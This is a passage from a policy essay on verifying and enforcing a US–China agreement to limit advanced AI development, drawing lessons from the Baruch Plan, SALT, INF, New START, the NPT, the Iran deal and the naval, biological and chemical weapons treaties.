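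Barnett is more optimistic, arguing that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI would probably be worried enough to stop someone else's. This is plausible when an agreement is new. But a pause might outlast the leaders who signed it, and their successors might be less afraid.

Fear of disaster also makes a threat to attack a dangerous project more believable and a threat to resume racing less so. Gan finds that if a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, even after catching the follower cheating. The threat to resume racing becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous. Until then, even perfect monitoring would not deter a follower if the worst punishment it fears is a renewed race.

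A state could make its threat more believable by taking the decision away from its leaders. Forethought suggests programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb data centres when they detect a violation, without waiting for human approval. That would remove the delay and the temptation to back down. But a false alarm could then destroy much of both economies, so this seems unwise unless verification becomes far more reliable than it is now.

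Governments could do more if they agreed in advance on who decides that a violation has occurred and what happens next. A critical essay on Plan A, *AI 2040*, objects that the plan explains at length how states would see and destroy each other's computing power but gives almost no procedures for making decisions.

### The case for optimism

Optimists reply that large AI projects are hard to hide and depend on very few suppliers. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) points out that only a few companies can design advanced AI chips and only a few factories can make them. Most existing chips are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power station produces, and sales records can help find the rest. The AI Futures Project estimates that the US and China could locate 98.5% of existing chips. It calculates that a hidden programme using the remaining 1.5% would need more than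 a decade to achieve an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage.

That is consistent with the short times in the table, which measure how quickly a country could break the training limit. Even 1.5% of the data-centre chips that Nvidia shipped in 2023 would be about 60,000, and that many H100s could perform 10^24 operations in nine hours. The hidden programme could therefore break the limit almost immediately and still take many years to do the research that leads to superintelligence, because it would have so few chips for experiments.

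The estimate of more than a decade would be much too long if the programme stole a model that could already do that research, or quickly learned of algorithmic advances made elsewhere. Starting early helps with both.

Visibility offers less protection against an open breakout, since everyone would already know about it. With it, other states would still know which sites to disable, and a violator that lost its chips would struggle to replace them if it didn't control the factories. This is a better defence against smaller countries than against China or the US, which both have chip factories of their own.

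Astral Codex Ten also accepts that the advantage will fade as chips and algorithms improve. Plan A therefore aims to use the time an agreement provides to make advanced AI safe within a decade or two.

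## What does nuclear arms control show?

Governments have negotiated over nuclear weapons since 1946, and researchers look to that history more than any other for lessons about AI treaties. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on the history and finds that it is often more useful as a warning than as a template.

### The Baruch Plan

In the summer of 1946, the US had a few atomic bombs and was the only country with any. On 14 June, Bernard Baruch told the new UN Atomic Energy Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). Baruch proposed an international authority that would control the raw materials and run every dangerous nuclear activity itself.

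The US and the Soviet Union disagreed about whether inspection or disarmament should come first. Under Baruch's plan, inspectors would enter every country first, and the US would give up its bombs once the system worked. This would have opened the Soviet Union to inspection while the US kept its monopoly. Days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning and destroying the bombs first and setting up controls afterwards, which would have disarmed the US before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. Negotiations lasted until the first Soviet test in 1949, and the commission ended in 1952, according to *you need to know about the baruch plan*.

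Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, attribute the failure of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 US proposal for international control of atomic energy, to the growing Cold War, fears for national sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues, also covered in Hatz's review, conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. A freeze on AI would invite the same suspicion, since it would preserve the US lead. But the US is only months ahead and has no monopoly, so China would be giving up less than Stalin would have. The problem of who goes first would remain, because the first country to open its data centres would reveal their locations in return for a promise.

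### The hydrogen bomb ban that nobody proposed

After the Soviet test, scientific advisers to the US Atomic Energy Commission considered whether to develop the hydrogen bomb, which nobody yet knew how to make. They all hoped to avoid developing it. Two of them, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, suggested inviting other countries to pledge not to develop it either. The pledge would need no inspectors, because no country could be sure its weapon worked without testing it, and other countries could detect a test from far away.

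McGeorge Bundy, a former US national security adviser, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that President Truman was never offered the option of seeking an agreement with the Soviet Union not to develop the hydrogen bomb. Truman heard only the case for building it and the case for giving it up alone. At a seven-minute meeting in January 1950, he asked whether the Russians could build it, was told they could, and decided to go ahead. Bundy blames secrecy, which kept the question among a few officials, and the distrust left by the failure to agree on international control of atomic energy in 1946. In early 1952 the science administrator Vannevar Bush urged the secretary of state to seek a ban before the first test, but the programme had too much momentum. The US tested its first hydrogen device that November, and the Soviet Union followed within a year.

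Bundy doesn't claim that Stalin would have agreed, but asking would have been fairly safe. The physicist Herbert York later compared the two programmes and concluded that the US could have waited for a Soviet test before starting work and still caught up in time. A country that waited for proof of a rival's intelligence explosion might not be able to catch up. A secret training run also leaves no fallout for other countries to detect.

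The United States may even have helped the Soviet Union by testing first. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) argues that debris from the American test may well have revealed the key to the design, which was to compress the fuel strongly. Britain learned this from the debris of a Soviet test in 1955.

### Limits on what satellites could see

The first agreements followed the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. In June 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct hotline for messages in a crisis. It limited no weapons and needed no verification. In August they signed a treaty with Britain banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Underground tests stayed legal because the two sides couldn't agree on the inspections needed to tell small explosions from earthquakes. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, but both countries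 kept developing new warheads through underground tests.

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced two agreements in 1972. The Soviet Union again rejected inspectors as potential spies, so both agreements relied on satellites and other remote sensors, which each side promised not to interfere with. Satellites could count missile silos and submarines, but they couldn't see how many warheads a missile carried. The first agreement therefore froze the number of launchers, and both countries went on fitting several warheads to each missile. A cap on training compute could fail in the same way, by limiting what inspectors can count while developers improve the rest.

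The other agreement, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, stayed in force until the US withdrew in 2002. Missile defences needed enormous radars that took years to build. US satellites spotted an illegal one near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, before it was working, and the Soviet Union admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. The slow response did little harm because the violation did not give the Soviet Union an effective missile defence.

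### Inspectors at the factory gate

Inspections became possible only after relations improved. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared in 1985 that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. Their 1986 talks broke down over American plans for missile defence, as Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* recounts. But in 1987 they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres.

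A complete ban is easier to check than a limit, because a single missile proves a violation. The two countries exchanged lists of their missiles and bases, and inspectors visited to count and measure. Under this treaty and the next, teams of 30 monitors lived beside missile plants in each other's territory. They could not go inside, but they checked everything that came out and was large enough to hold a banned missile, with an X-ray scanner if necessary. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, a 2023 study by Mauricio Baker, describes these methods. Flight tests also helped with verification, since neither country could develop a new missile without them and each could track the other's by radar. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the US withdrew over the Russian missile described in the previous section.

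New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. During an inspection, the host opened the front of a missile but put a soft cover over the warheads, so inspectors could count them without seeing their design. The sealed auditing room proposed for AI data centres relies on the same principle but would need far more complicated equipment.

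### How New START ended

The inspections stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19, long before the treaty ended, and never resumed. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, saying that Russia could not admit American inspectors while the US and its allies sought its defeat in Ukraine. Both countries said they would still respect the limits, but neither could check the other's compliance on site during the treaty's last three years.

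New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than 50 years. Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the US did the same. Trump wanted a new treaty that included China, but China refused, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). China has just over 600 warheads, while the US and Russia have about 4,000 each. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that Russia replied that a wider treaty should also cover Britain and France.

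The day after the treaty expired, the Kremlin said both sides saw the need to start talks as soon as possible. Six months later there was still no dialogue, according to Коммерсантъ's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said the talks should have begun "yesterday" and would take a long time (DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026)). On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and repeated the 1985 declaration. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no negotiations on limits, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

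New START failed because of the war in Ukraine and China's rise as a third nuclear power, not because inspectors couldn't count warheads. An AI agreement between the US and China would also be vulnerable to a conflict over another issue, most obviously Taiwan, and to the rise of a third power.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and rests on an unequal bargain. The five countries that already had nuclear weapons could keep them but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire them, and in return gained access to civilian nuclear technology. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues think the superpowers could agree on the treaty only because each was already vulnerable to the other and both wanted to keep the number of nuclear-armed countries small.

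The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that members without nuclear weapons aren't diverting civilian material to make them. It works much like an auditor:

1. Each state declares its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it.
2. Inspectors compare the accounts with what is there by counting, weighing and taking samples. They check many containers roughly, to find large thefts, and a random few very precisely, to find small ones.
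3. Seals and cameras watch the material between visits.
4. If the figures don't match, the agency asks for an explanation. It can report serious cases to the UN Security Council, and the member states decide what to do.

International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors aim to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly the amount needed for a first bomb, before anyone could turn it into a weapon. The agency sets this quantity at 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Critics think a bomb could need between an eighth and half as much. For the most sensitive material, inspectors aim for a 90 to 95% chance of detecting diversion. They typically visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on how much work the material would need before it could be used in a bomb.

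The International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) early inspection system had a serious gap. It was not set up to find secret facilities, because its designers expected intelligence agencies to do that. In 1991 inspectors learned that Iraq had nearly built a bomb, partly in buildings next to the ones they had been visiting. The IAEA then drew up the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit almost any location at short notice and test for stray nuclear particles. States must accept it separately, and many have not.

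Baker's study counts seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while they were NPT members without the right to have them. None acquired one while still a member, though North Korea left the treaty and then tested a bomb. No state is known to have tried to divert a significant quantity from a facility that the IAEA was inspecting under the treaty. The states that cheated did so elsewhere, which suggests that inspecting declared data centres would mostly push violations into hidden ones.

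### A breakout calculation for Iran

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was designed around breakout time, in this case the time Iran would need to make enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb. A rough version of the calculation is

$$\text{breakout time} = \frac{\text{enrichment work needed}}{\text{number of centrifuges}\times\text{work per centrifuge per year}}$$

Engineers measure this work in separative work units (SWU). Producing one significant quantity takes about 5,000 SWU from natural uranium but only about 1,500 from reactor fuel enriched to 3.5%, because most of the work goes into the first few per cent of enrichment.

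Before the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran had tonnes of low-enriched uranium and about 10,000 working centrifuges, each doing around 0.9 separative work units (SWU) a year, or 9,000 SWU in total. Enriching enough of that uranium further for one bomb would have taken 1,500 SWU, or two months. The deal allowed 5,060 working centrifuges and only 300 kg of low-enriched uranium gas. Under those limits, Iran would have needed about 13 months to do the 5,000 SWU required if it started with natural uranium, or about 11 months if it also used the permitted stockpile, close to the negotiators' target of a year. Inspectors had daily access to the main enrichment plant, so other countries would have had most of that time to respond.

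Monitoring also covered uranium mines and centrifuge factories, and Iran had to get approval for nuclear-related imports. But most of these measures would have expired after 10 to 25 years. The US left the deal in 2018, and Iran gradually stopped complying. In early 2023, a senior Pentagon official estimated the breakout time at about 12 days.

An AI agreement could follow the Iran nuclear deal, limiting chips as that deal limited centrifuges. A trained model is like a stockpile of enriched uranium, because most of the work has already been done. Inspectors could confirm that Iran had shipped nearly all its stockpile to Russia, but a country could hand over a model and secretly keep a copy.

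### How long the agreements took

In the table, each agreement's timeline starts at its first serious proposal or, for the hotline, at the crisis that prompted it. These starting points are partly judgement calls.

| Agreement | Starting point | Agreed or signed | In force | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | June 1946 | Never | Never | – |
| Hotline | October 1962 | June 1963 | June 1963 | 8 months |
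| Partial test ban | April 1954 | August 1963 | October 1963 | 9½ years |
| NPT | October 1958 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 11 years |
| ABM Treaty and SALT I | January 1967 | May 1972 | October 1972 | Almost 6 years |
| INF Treaty | November 1981 | December 1987 | June 1988 | 6½ years |
| START I | May 1982 | July 1991 | December 1994 | 12½ years |
| New START | April 2009 | April 2010 | February 2011 | 22 months |
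| Iran deal | November 2013 | July 2015 | January 2016 | 26 months |

Only the hotline took less than the 17 months in which AI progress becomes ten times as fast in the earlier illustrative calculation.

The work itself can take less time than these totals, which include years when one or both sides didn't want a deal. Once the US, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped trying to ban underground tests, they finished the test ban in ten days. New START was quick because its negotiators could reuse definitions and inspection procedures from START I, which had taken more than 12 years. Governments that waited for a takeoff to begin would therefore need most of a treaty already written, and preferably some inspectors already at work.

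### Does the comparison with AI hold?

The IAEA focuses on uranium and plutonium because obtaining weapon-grade material is the hardest step in making a bomb. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that AI has no equivalent to this material. Smugglers have moved advanced chips into China despite export controls, other countries can learn to make them, and better algorithms can partly replace them.

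Baker notes that the supply chain for chips is more concentrated than that for uranium, which makes chips easier to control in this respect. But chips don't emit radiation or leave particles for inspectors to find. The greatest difference is that physics fixes the amount of plutonium a bomb needs, while the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. If the plutonium requirement fell as fast, 8 kg would shrink to 300 g in three years, and the IAEA would have to keep rewriting its rules.

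**Warheads and software.** A missile is in one place, and inspectors can watch its owner cut it up, but a deleted AI model may survive in hidden copies. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that nuclear inspectors take physical measurements that any trained expert can check against an objective standard. No comparable test can reliably show in advance that an AI system will cause harm.

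**Deterrence and a race with one winner.** If Russia had hidden 50 warheads above its limit of 1,550, it would have had 3% more warheads but gained no real ability to disarm the US. Both countries could therefore accept imperfect verification. During an intelligence explosion, however, a small violation could grow into a large advantage, so states would probably demand much better verification than they had for nuclear weapons.

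Horowitz and Kahn, by contrast, argue that even one crude bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its quality. This describes today's AI well and makes a modest violation of an agreement less alarming. They accept that superintelligence might give the first mover a lasting advantage, but consider this unproven.

**Civilian uses.** Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, so most countries gave up little when they accepted controls on it. AI is already useful in almost every industry, so an offer of civilian technology like the NPT's might be more attractive in an AI treaty. It would also be more dangerous, because the same model might be useful to both a hospital and a weapons laboratory. Nuclear technology is dual-use too, since the centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material. But inspectors can measure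 how far uranium has been enriched, and they have no single measurement that distinguishes safe AI from dangerous AI.

### What Baker concluded and what has changed since

Despite these differences, Baker is cautiously optimistic in his study of rules for training AI on very large numbers of specialised chips. Baker thinks that, with enough preparation, verifying compliance would involve few obstacles that nuclear inspectors had not already overcome.

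Companies and governments would worry about secrecy, but nearly all states have agreed to tell the IAEA where their nuclear energy facilities are. Baker roughly estimates that the direct costs of inspections would be no higher than those of the IAEA, which spent about $150 million on verification in 2022. Inspectors would lack legal powers at first, but the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA started with research reactors, and the superpowers accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before long-range ones.

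Baker therefore recommends two preparations: developing ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and setting up a limited inspection system that governments can quickly strengthen. The second is a good answer to the long negotiating times in the table. Governments strengthened the IAEA only after the shock of Iraq, but the agency already had inspectors and legal powers by then.

The record behind this optimism is good but limited. The strongest system for each kind of nuclear treaty has had no known major failure. However, neither superpower seems to have attempted the worst violation, which is secretly keeping far more weapons than the limits allowed. Few states have tested the Additional Protocol by cheating.

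Later research has made the technical problem look harder. Baker's 2023 study considered only training and relied on features built into AI chips. The 2025 paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues treats those features as only one of six layers. Sastry and colleagues, whose 2024 work Hatz discusses, point out that releasing a model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine hardware controls.

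Some researchers still want to adapt nuclear institutions to AI. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would base AI versions of the IAEA and the NPT on control of computing power. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, thinks a nuclear-style system may suit AI that poses serious risks, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor. The largest training runs meet the last two conditions today, but a model that anyone can download and run on a few chips does not, even if it poses serious risks.

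## What do naval limits and bans on chemical and biological weapons show?

States have also tried to limit warships, biological weapons and chemical weapons, with very different results. The great powers limited their battleships for more than a decade without inspectors. The Soviet Union signed a ban on biological weapons and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Under a ban on chemical weapons, states destroyed every stockpile they had declared. Two theories from political science explain much of why the results differed, and have implications for AI.

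### When inspections reveal too much

Arms races are expensive, and rivals could save money by agreeing to the same balance of forces without building the weapons. They rarely do, usually because each fears the other will cheat in secret, according to the standard explanation. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this explanation is incomplete, because a state could always prove its honesty by letting inspectors go wherever they liked. They argue that states refuse such access because inspections thorough enough to reveal cheating may also reveal military weaknesses.

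Iraq is their starkest example. It had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office. That office had hidden the weapons programmes, but it also protected Saddam. The US was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. US officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

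Coe and Vaynman model a state that might arm secretly and a rival that watches it. If we ignore the discounting of future benefits, the first state complies when

$$[p + d(1-p)]\,S \ \ge\ pG - k$$

The right side is the temptation to cheat, where *p* is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, *G* is the gain from success and *k* is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected penalty, where *S* is the reward for compliance that a cheat would lose and *d* is the chance that the rival detects a programme before it succeeds. A successful cheat also loses the reward, because success reveals the programme.

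Suppose *p* is 10%, *S* is 10 and *k* is 1. If success is worth 40, the rival needs a 22% chance of detection in each period. If success is worth 80, the rival needs a 67% chance. Suppose also that inspections good enough to give more than a 50% chance would show the rival where to attack. The two states could make a deal if success is worth 40, but not if it is worth 80.

If inspections revealed nothing except cheating, a deal would always be possible in the model, however tempting the prize. This is encouraging for AI, where the prize might be enormous, and a strong reason to develop audits that protect secrets. But the result assumes that a state that catches its rival cheating can respond at least as well as if it had never signed. A state that had paused its AI research might need months to restart.

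Coe and Vaynman expect agreement to be easier when a trusted third party inspects, when satellites and other sensors can replace inspectors, and when both societies are open. The US and China are not both open societies. The historical evidence for the theory comes from three settings, including the Cold War, that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. This evidence shows that the problem has blocked important agreements, but not that it explains every failure.

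### When civilian and military technology look alike

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) adds two properties of the technology itself. The first is how easily outsiders can tell its military and civilian versions apart, since inspectors need to see more when the two look alike. The second is how widely the economy and the armed forces use the technology. When it is in wide use, inspectors will learn about much more than the weapon they came to check.

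Vaynman and Volpe applied this to 24 military technologies. Some changed category over time, which gave 29 cases.

| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| Military version easy to recognise | Long-range missiles since 1970. Best prospects for agreement (2 cases) | Warships, tanks, aircraft. Agreements with no inspections or restricted ones (16 cases) |
| Military version hard to recognise | Nuclear and chemical technology. Some agreements, often narrow or with intrusive inspections (6 cases) | Cyber weapons, drones, biotechnology since 1953. Almost no agreements (5 cases) |

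How easily a technology's military and civilian uses can be told apart can change over time. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for its nuclear missiles and its space programme. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, largely because the US wanted to inspect both and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still used open launch pads. The US stopped asking for inspections, which made the agreements of that decade easier to reach.

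Satellites, by contrast, became harder to control through treaties. Once spacecraft could dock with each other, the same manoeuvre could repair a satellite or sabotage it. Armies and companies also came to depend on satellites. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

The pattern is persuasive but not conclusive. Vaynman and Volpe used written criteria, but they classified the technologies themselves, knowing which agreements had succeeded. Also, only five cases fall in the worst category.

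### Where AI falls

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in that worst category and expect insurmountable obstacles to controlling it. Military and civilian AI differ mainly in their code, so inspectors would have to look inside the systems. But so many other weapons and products will use AI that even a limited inspection could reveal a great deal. Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do with AI instead of what they possess. Other states could then respond only after the harm was done, which would often be too late in a rapid takeoff.

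This prediction is about military uses of AI, but a cap on training compute would apply to a hospital's model as much as to an army's, so inspectors wouldn't need to tell them apart. Coe and Vaynman discuss a similar solution for motor vehicles in a footnote. Between the world wars, the great powers could have banned all of them, civilian and military, and spies might have been enough to check compliance. But the civilian economy would have lost a great deal. MIRI's draft treaty would impose the same kind of loss to make verification easier.

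Vaynman and Volpe also excluded components and enabling technologies, such as microprocessors and electricity, which they note states have had little reason to limit. AI is more like electricity than a battleship, so their forecast goes beyond the cases they tested. A rapid takeoff might give states a reason to limit an enabling technology for the first time.

Breadth of use still counts against a compute cap, because inspectors would enter data centres that hold commercial and perhaps military secrets. A cap would be more workable if developers trained their largest models at a few dedicated sites, armed forces kept their own systems elsewhere, and a sealed audit withstood serious attempts to break it. It would be less workable if better algorithms let smaller clusters do the same work, or if armed forces came to rely on the same data centres as AI developers.

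### The Washington Naval Treaty

In February 1922 Britain, the US, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited their battleships and battlecruisers. Britain and the US could each keep 525,000 tons of these ships and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. New battleships could weigh no more than 35,000 tons, and with a few exceptions the five countries stopped building them for ten years. Japan accepted its lower share partly because Britain and the US promised not to strengthen their bases in much of the western Pacific.

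The treaty had no inspectors and hardly needed them, because battleships took years to build, usually in the open. Britain's naval command was sure it would soon hear of a new one. The other signatories would therefore learn of a large violation long before it gave the violator a military advantage.

The same powers failed to limit aircraft and armies. Factories could switch from airliners to bombers, and countries with conscription could expand their armies rapidly. Inspections could have dealt with this, as they had in Germany after the First World War. But Britain refused them because they would have revealed that some of its military stocks were dangerously low. Both theories fit the contrast with naval limits well.

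Spies were less good at measuring ships. Germany never joined the Washington treaty, but a separate agreement with Britain limited its fleet. Germany announced the battleship *Bismarck* at 35,000 tons, but it was actually 41,700 tons, or 19% more (Dodge 2026, *Enduring Arms Control Myths*). Britain fully realised this only six years after construction began, and 17 months after the ship sank. The extra 19% made little difference to the naval balance. A training run 19% over a compute cap probably wouldn't matter much either, but a large hidden cluster would matter far more.

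The treaty also redirected the competition. It limited the size of cruisers but not their number, so navies built many at the maximum of 10,000 tons. Another treaty in 1930 capped the totals for Britain, the US and Japan. The first treaty also let the US and Japan turn unfinished capital ships into aircraft carriers. Two that Japan converted, *Akagi* and *Kaga*, later took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor. Limits on pretraining could similarly push AI developers towards reinforcement learning, as Kaplan has warned.

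Coe and Vaynman still count the naval treaties as a partial success, because they reduced spending on large warships for over a decade. The treaties ended for political reasons. Japan's leaders no longer accepted an inferior ratio, and in December 1934 they gave the required two years' notice. In 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons. It took four years to complete, so other navies had time to respond.

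### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but they may use the same organisms for peaceful purposes such as making vaccines. The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The US gave up little by joining. It had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because it saw little military use for them.

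The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, officially a civilian pharmaceutical organisation, and the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and the US suspected a weapons accident but couldn't prove it. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, 17 years after the convention took effect.

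Vaynman and Volpe count the convention as the only agreement in their worst category, and they think its verification problems support their theory. States later spent six years negotiating an inspection system. The US rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheats and would put commercial and defence secrets at risk, which are the two problems the theory predicts.

A US-Chinese promise not to build superintelligence would have the same weakness if it came without inspections. It might still serve as a public standard, since no government now openly defends having biological weapons. Pasechnik's defection also shows the value of insiders who speak out, but his information came more than a decade late, and an intelligence explosion could be over in a year or two.

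### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. Each must declare its chemical weapons and destroy them while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons watch. Members also declare factories that make or use certain chemicals, and inspectors visit some of these factories. The strictest rules apply to substances with almost no peaceful use, such as the nerve agent sarin, while common industrial chemicals are subject to lighter checks.

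Vaynman and Volpe point out that chemical technology is unusual because it is used throughout civilian industry, while armed forces confine chemical weapons to specialised units. Factory inspections therefore threaten trade secrets more than military secrets, and chemical companies pressed for limits on what inspectors could see. During the most intrusive visits, the host may cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers. An AI agreement couldn't let hosts log off, because inspectors would need to examine the computers.

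Any member can demand one of those intrusive visits, called challenge inspections, at any site in another member's territory, and the other member has no right to refuse. No member has ever demanded one, probably because the accuser would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing and might face a demand in return. The host can keep inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could finish a training run at the limit in MIRI's draft treaty in about half that time. An AI agreement would need faster inspections, and it should make them routine so that asking for one isn't an accusation.

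Eight countries declared a total of about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. The US destroyed the last of them in July 2023, 11 years after the final deadline. The treaty was only partly responsible, since Congress had ordered the destruction of most US chemical weapons in 1985. But inspectors confirmed the destruction in every country, which no country could have achieved by acting alone.

Some members kept or made weapons they hadn't declared. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, but international investigators concluded that its government used sarin in a 2017 attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun that killed more than 80 people. Russia then vetoed the renewal of the investigators' mandate. Russia finished destroying its own declared stockpile in September 2017, but according to Britain, Russian operatives used a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury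 less than six months later. Like nuclear inspectors, chemical weapons inspectors were much better at supervising the destruction of declared weapons than at finding hidden ones.

### A century of arms control, according to Dodge

Michaela Dodge, whose article with Hochberg opposed AI arms control, published a broader critique of arms control in August 2026. Dodge concludes that the US would probably be safer without arms control treaties as it has usually pursued them. Dodge identifies five mistaken beliefs behind US policy: that trade brings peace, that negotiating improves relations, that rivals copy US restraint, that rivals think like Americans, and that rivals will keep their promises or can be made to.

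Dodge's most important point is that weapons serve political aims, so a state that needs a weapon for those aims won't give it up, and will cheat if it has signed a treaty. Dodge quotes the strategist Colin Gray, who thought the hostility that makes arms control desirable also makes it fail. Dodge also expects dictatorships to cheat more than democracies, as in the article with Hochberg.

Dodge also argues that detection isn't enough. For several years after the First World War, Allied inspectors could go almost anywhere in Germany at any time. They found violations, but Britain and France did little about them. Governments that have promised voters safety through a treaty don't want to announce that it has failed. Decades later, the US stayed in the INF Treaty for five years after publicly accusing Russia of breaking it. This is a serious problem for Coe and Vaynman's model, which assumes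 that a state will punish the cheating it detects.

However, Dodge's conclusion is too broad. The paper concentrates on naval and nuclear agreements, and the chemical weapons treaty fits its argument poorly. Russia kept destroying its declared weapons for three years after seizing Crimea, and the US finished destroying its own during the war in Ukraine. Gray might have replied, probably correctly, that neither country needed those weapons any more, but destroying them still removed thousands of tonnes of nerve agent that someone could have stolen or used.

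Dodge also complains that rivals use treaties to gain an advantage. The US has done so too. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, identifies disarmament, stability and advantage as three defensible aims, and argues that the Nixon administration combined them when it negotiated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. A rival's self-interest therefore doesn't prove that an agreement is bad, because each side only has to prefer the agreement to having no agreement.

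In *Why Arms Control?* (2020), Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House arms control official, argues that verified nuclear treaties reduced the risk of nuclear use and arguably kept the arms race from getting worse. Dodge notes that despite the agreements of 1972, Soviet strategic warheads rose from about 2,500 that year to more than 10,000 in the late 1980s. Neither argument is decisive, because nobody knows how many warheads the Soviet Union would have built without limits.

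Dodge's advice is useful even to people who want an AI treaty. It includes giving every negotiation a team to challenge optimistic assumptions, and requiring the government to say before ratification how it would respond to the most likely violations. The second measure is particularly important for AI, because there may be no time to debate a response after a violation.

A compute cap would share features with both the naval and the biological treaties. Large data centres are about as visible as battleships, but their overlap with civilian technology is closer to that of biological weapons.

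| Agreement | Can rivals count what it limits? | Civilian overlap | Inspection | Payoff from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Yes, though not weigh it exactly | Low | None; spies and press reports were enough | Slow, because battleships took years to build |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No | Very high | None | Uncertain, because the weapons are hard to control |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Declared stocks only | High in industry, low in the armed forces | Routine visits; challenge inspections never used | Useful for local attacks, but not for dominance |
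| AI compute cap | Large data centres, but not scattered chips | Very high | Would need chip counts and audits of computing | Possibly fast and decisive in a rapid takeoff |

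## What have governments agreed on advanced and military AI so far?

No international agreement limits how capable AI may become or how fast companies may develop it. The US and China have agreed to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, to hold a dialogue on AI, and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. A US official has described an understanding that people should stay involved in military decisions made by AI, but neither government has published it.

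### From Woodside to Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping discussed the dangers of AI at Woodside, California, in November 2023 and authorised their governments to start talks. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi appeared serious about creating an emergency channel. Delegations met in Geneva in 2024, but four people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic. The Chinese delegates soon turned to US export controls, which Beijing sees as an attempt to hold China back.

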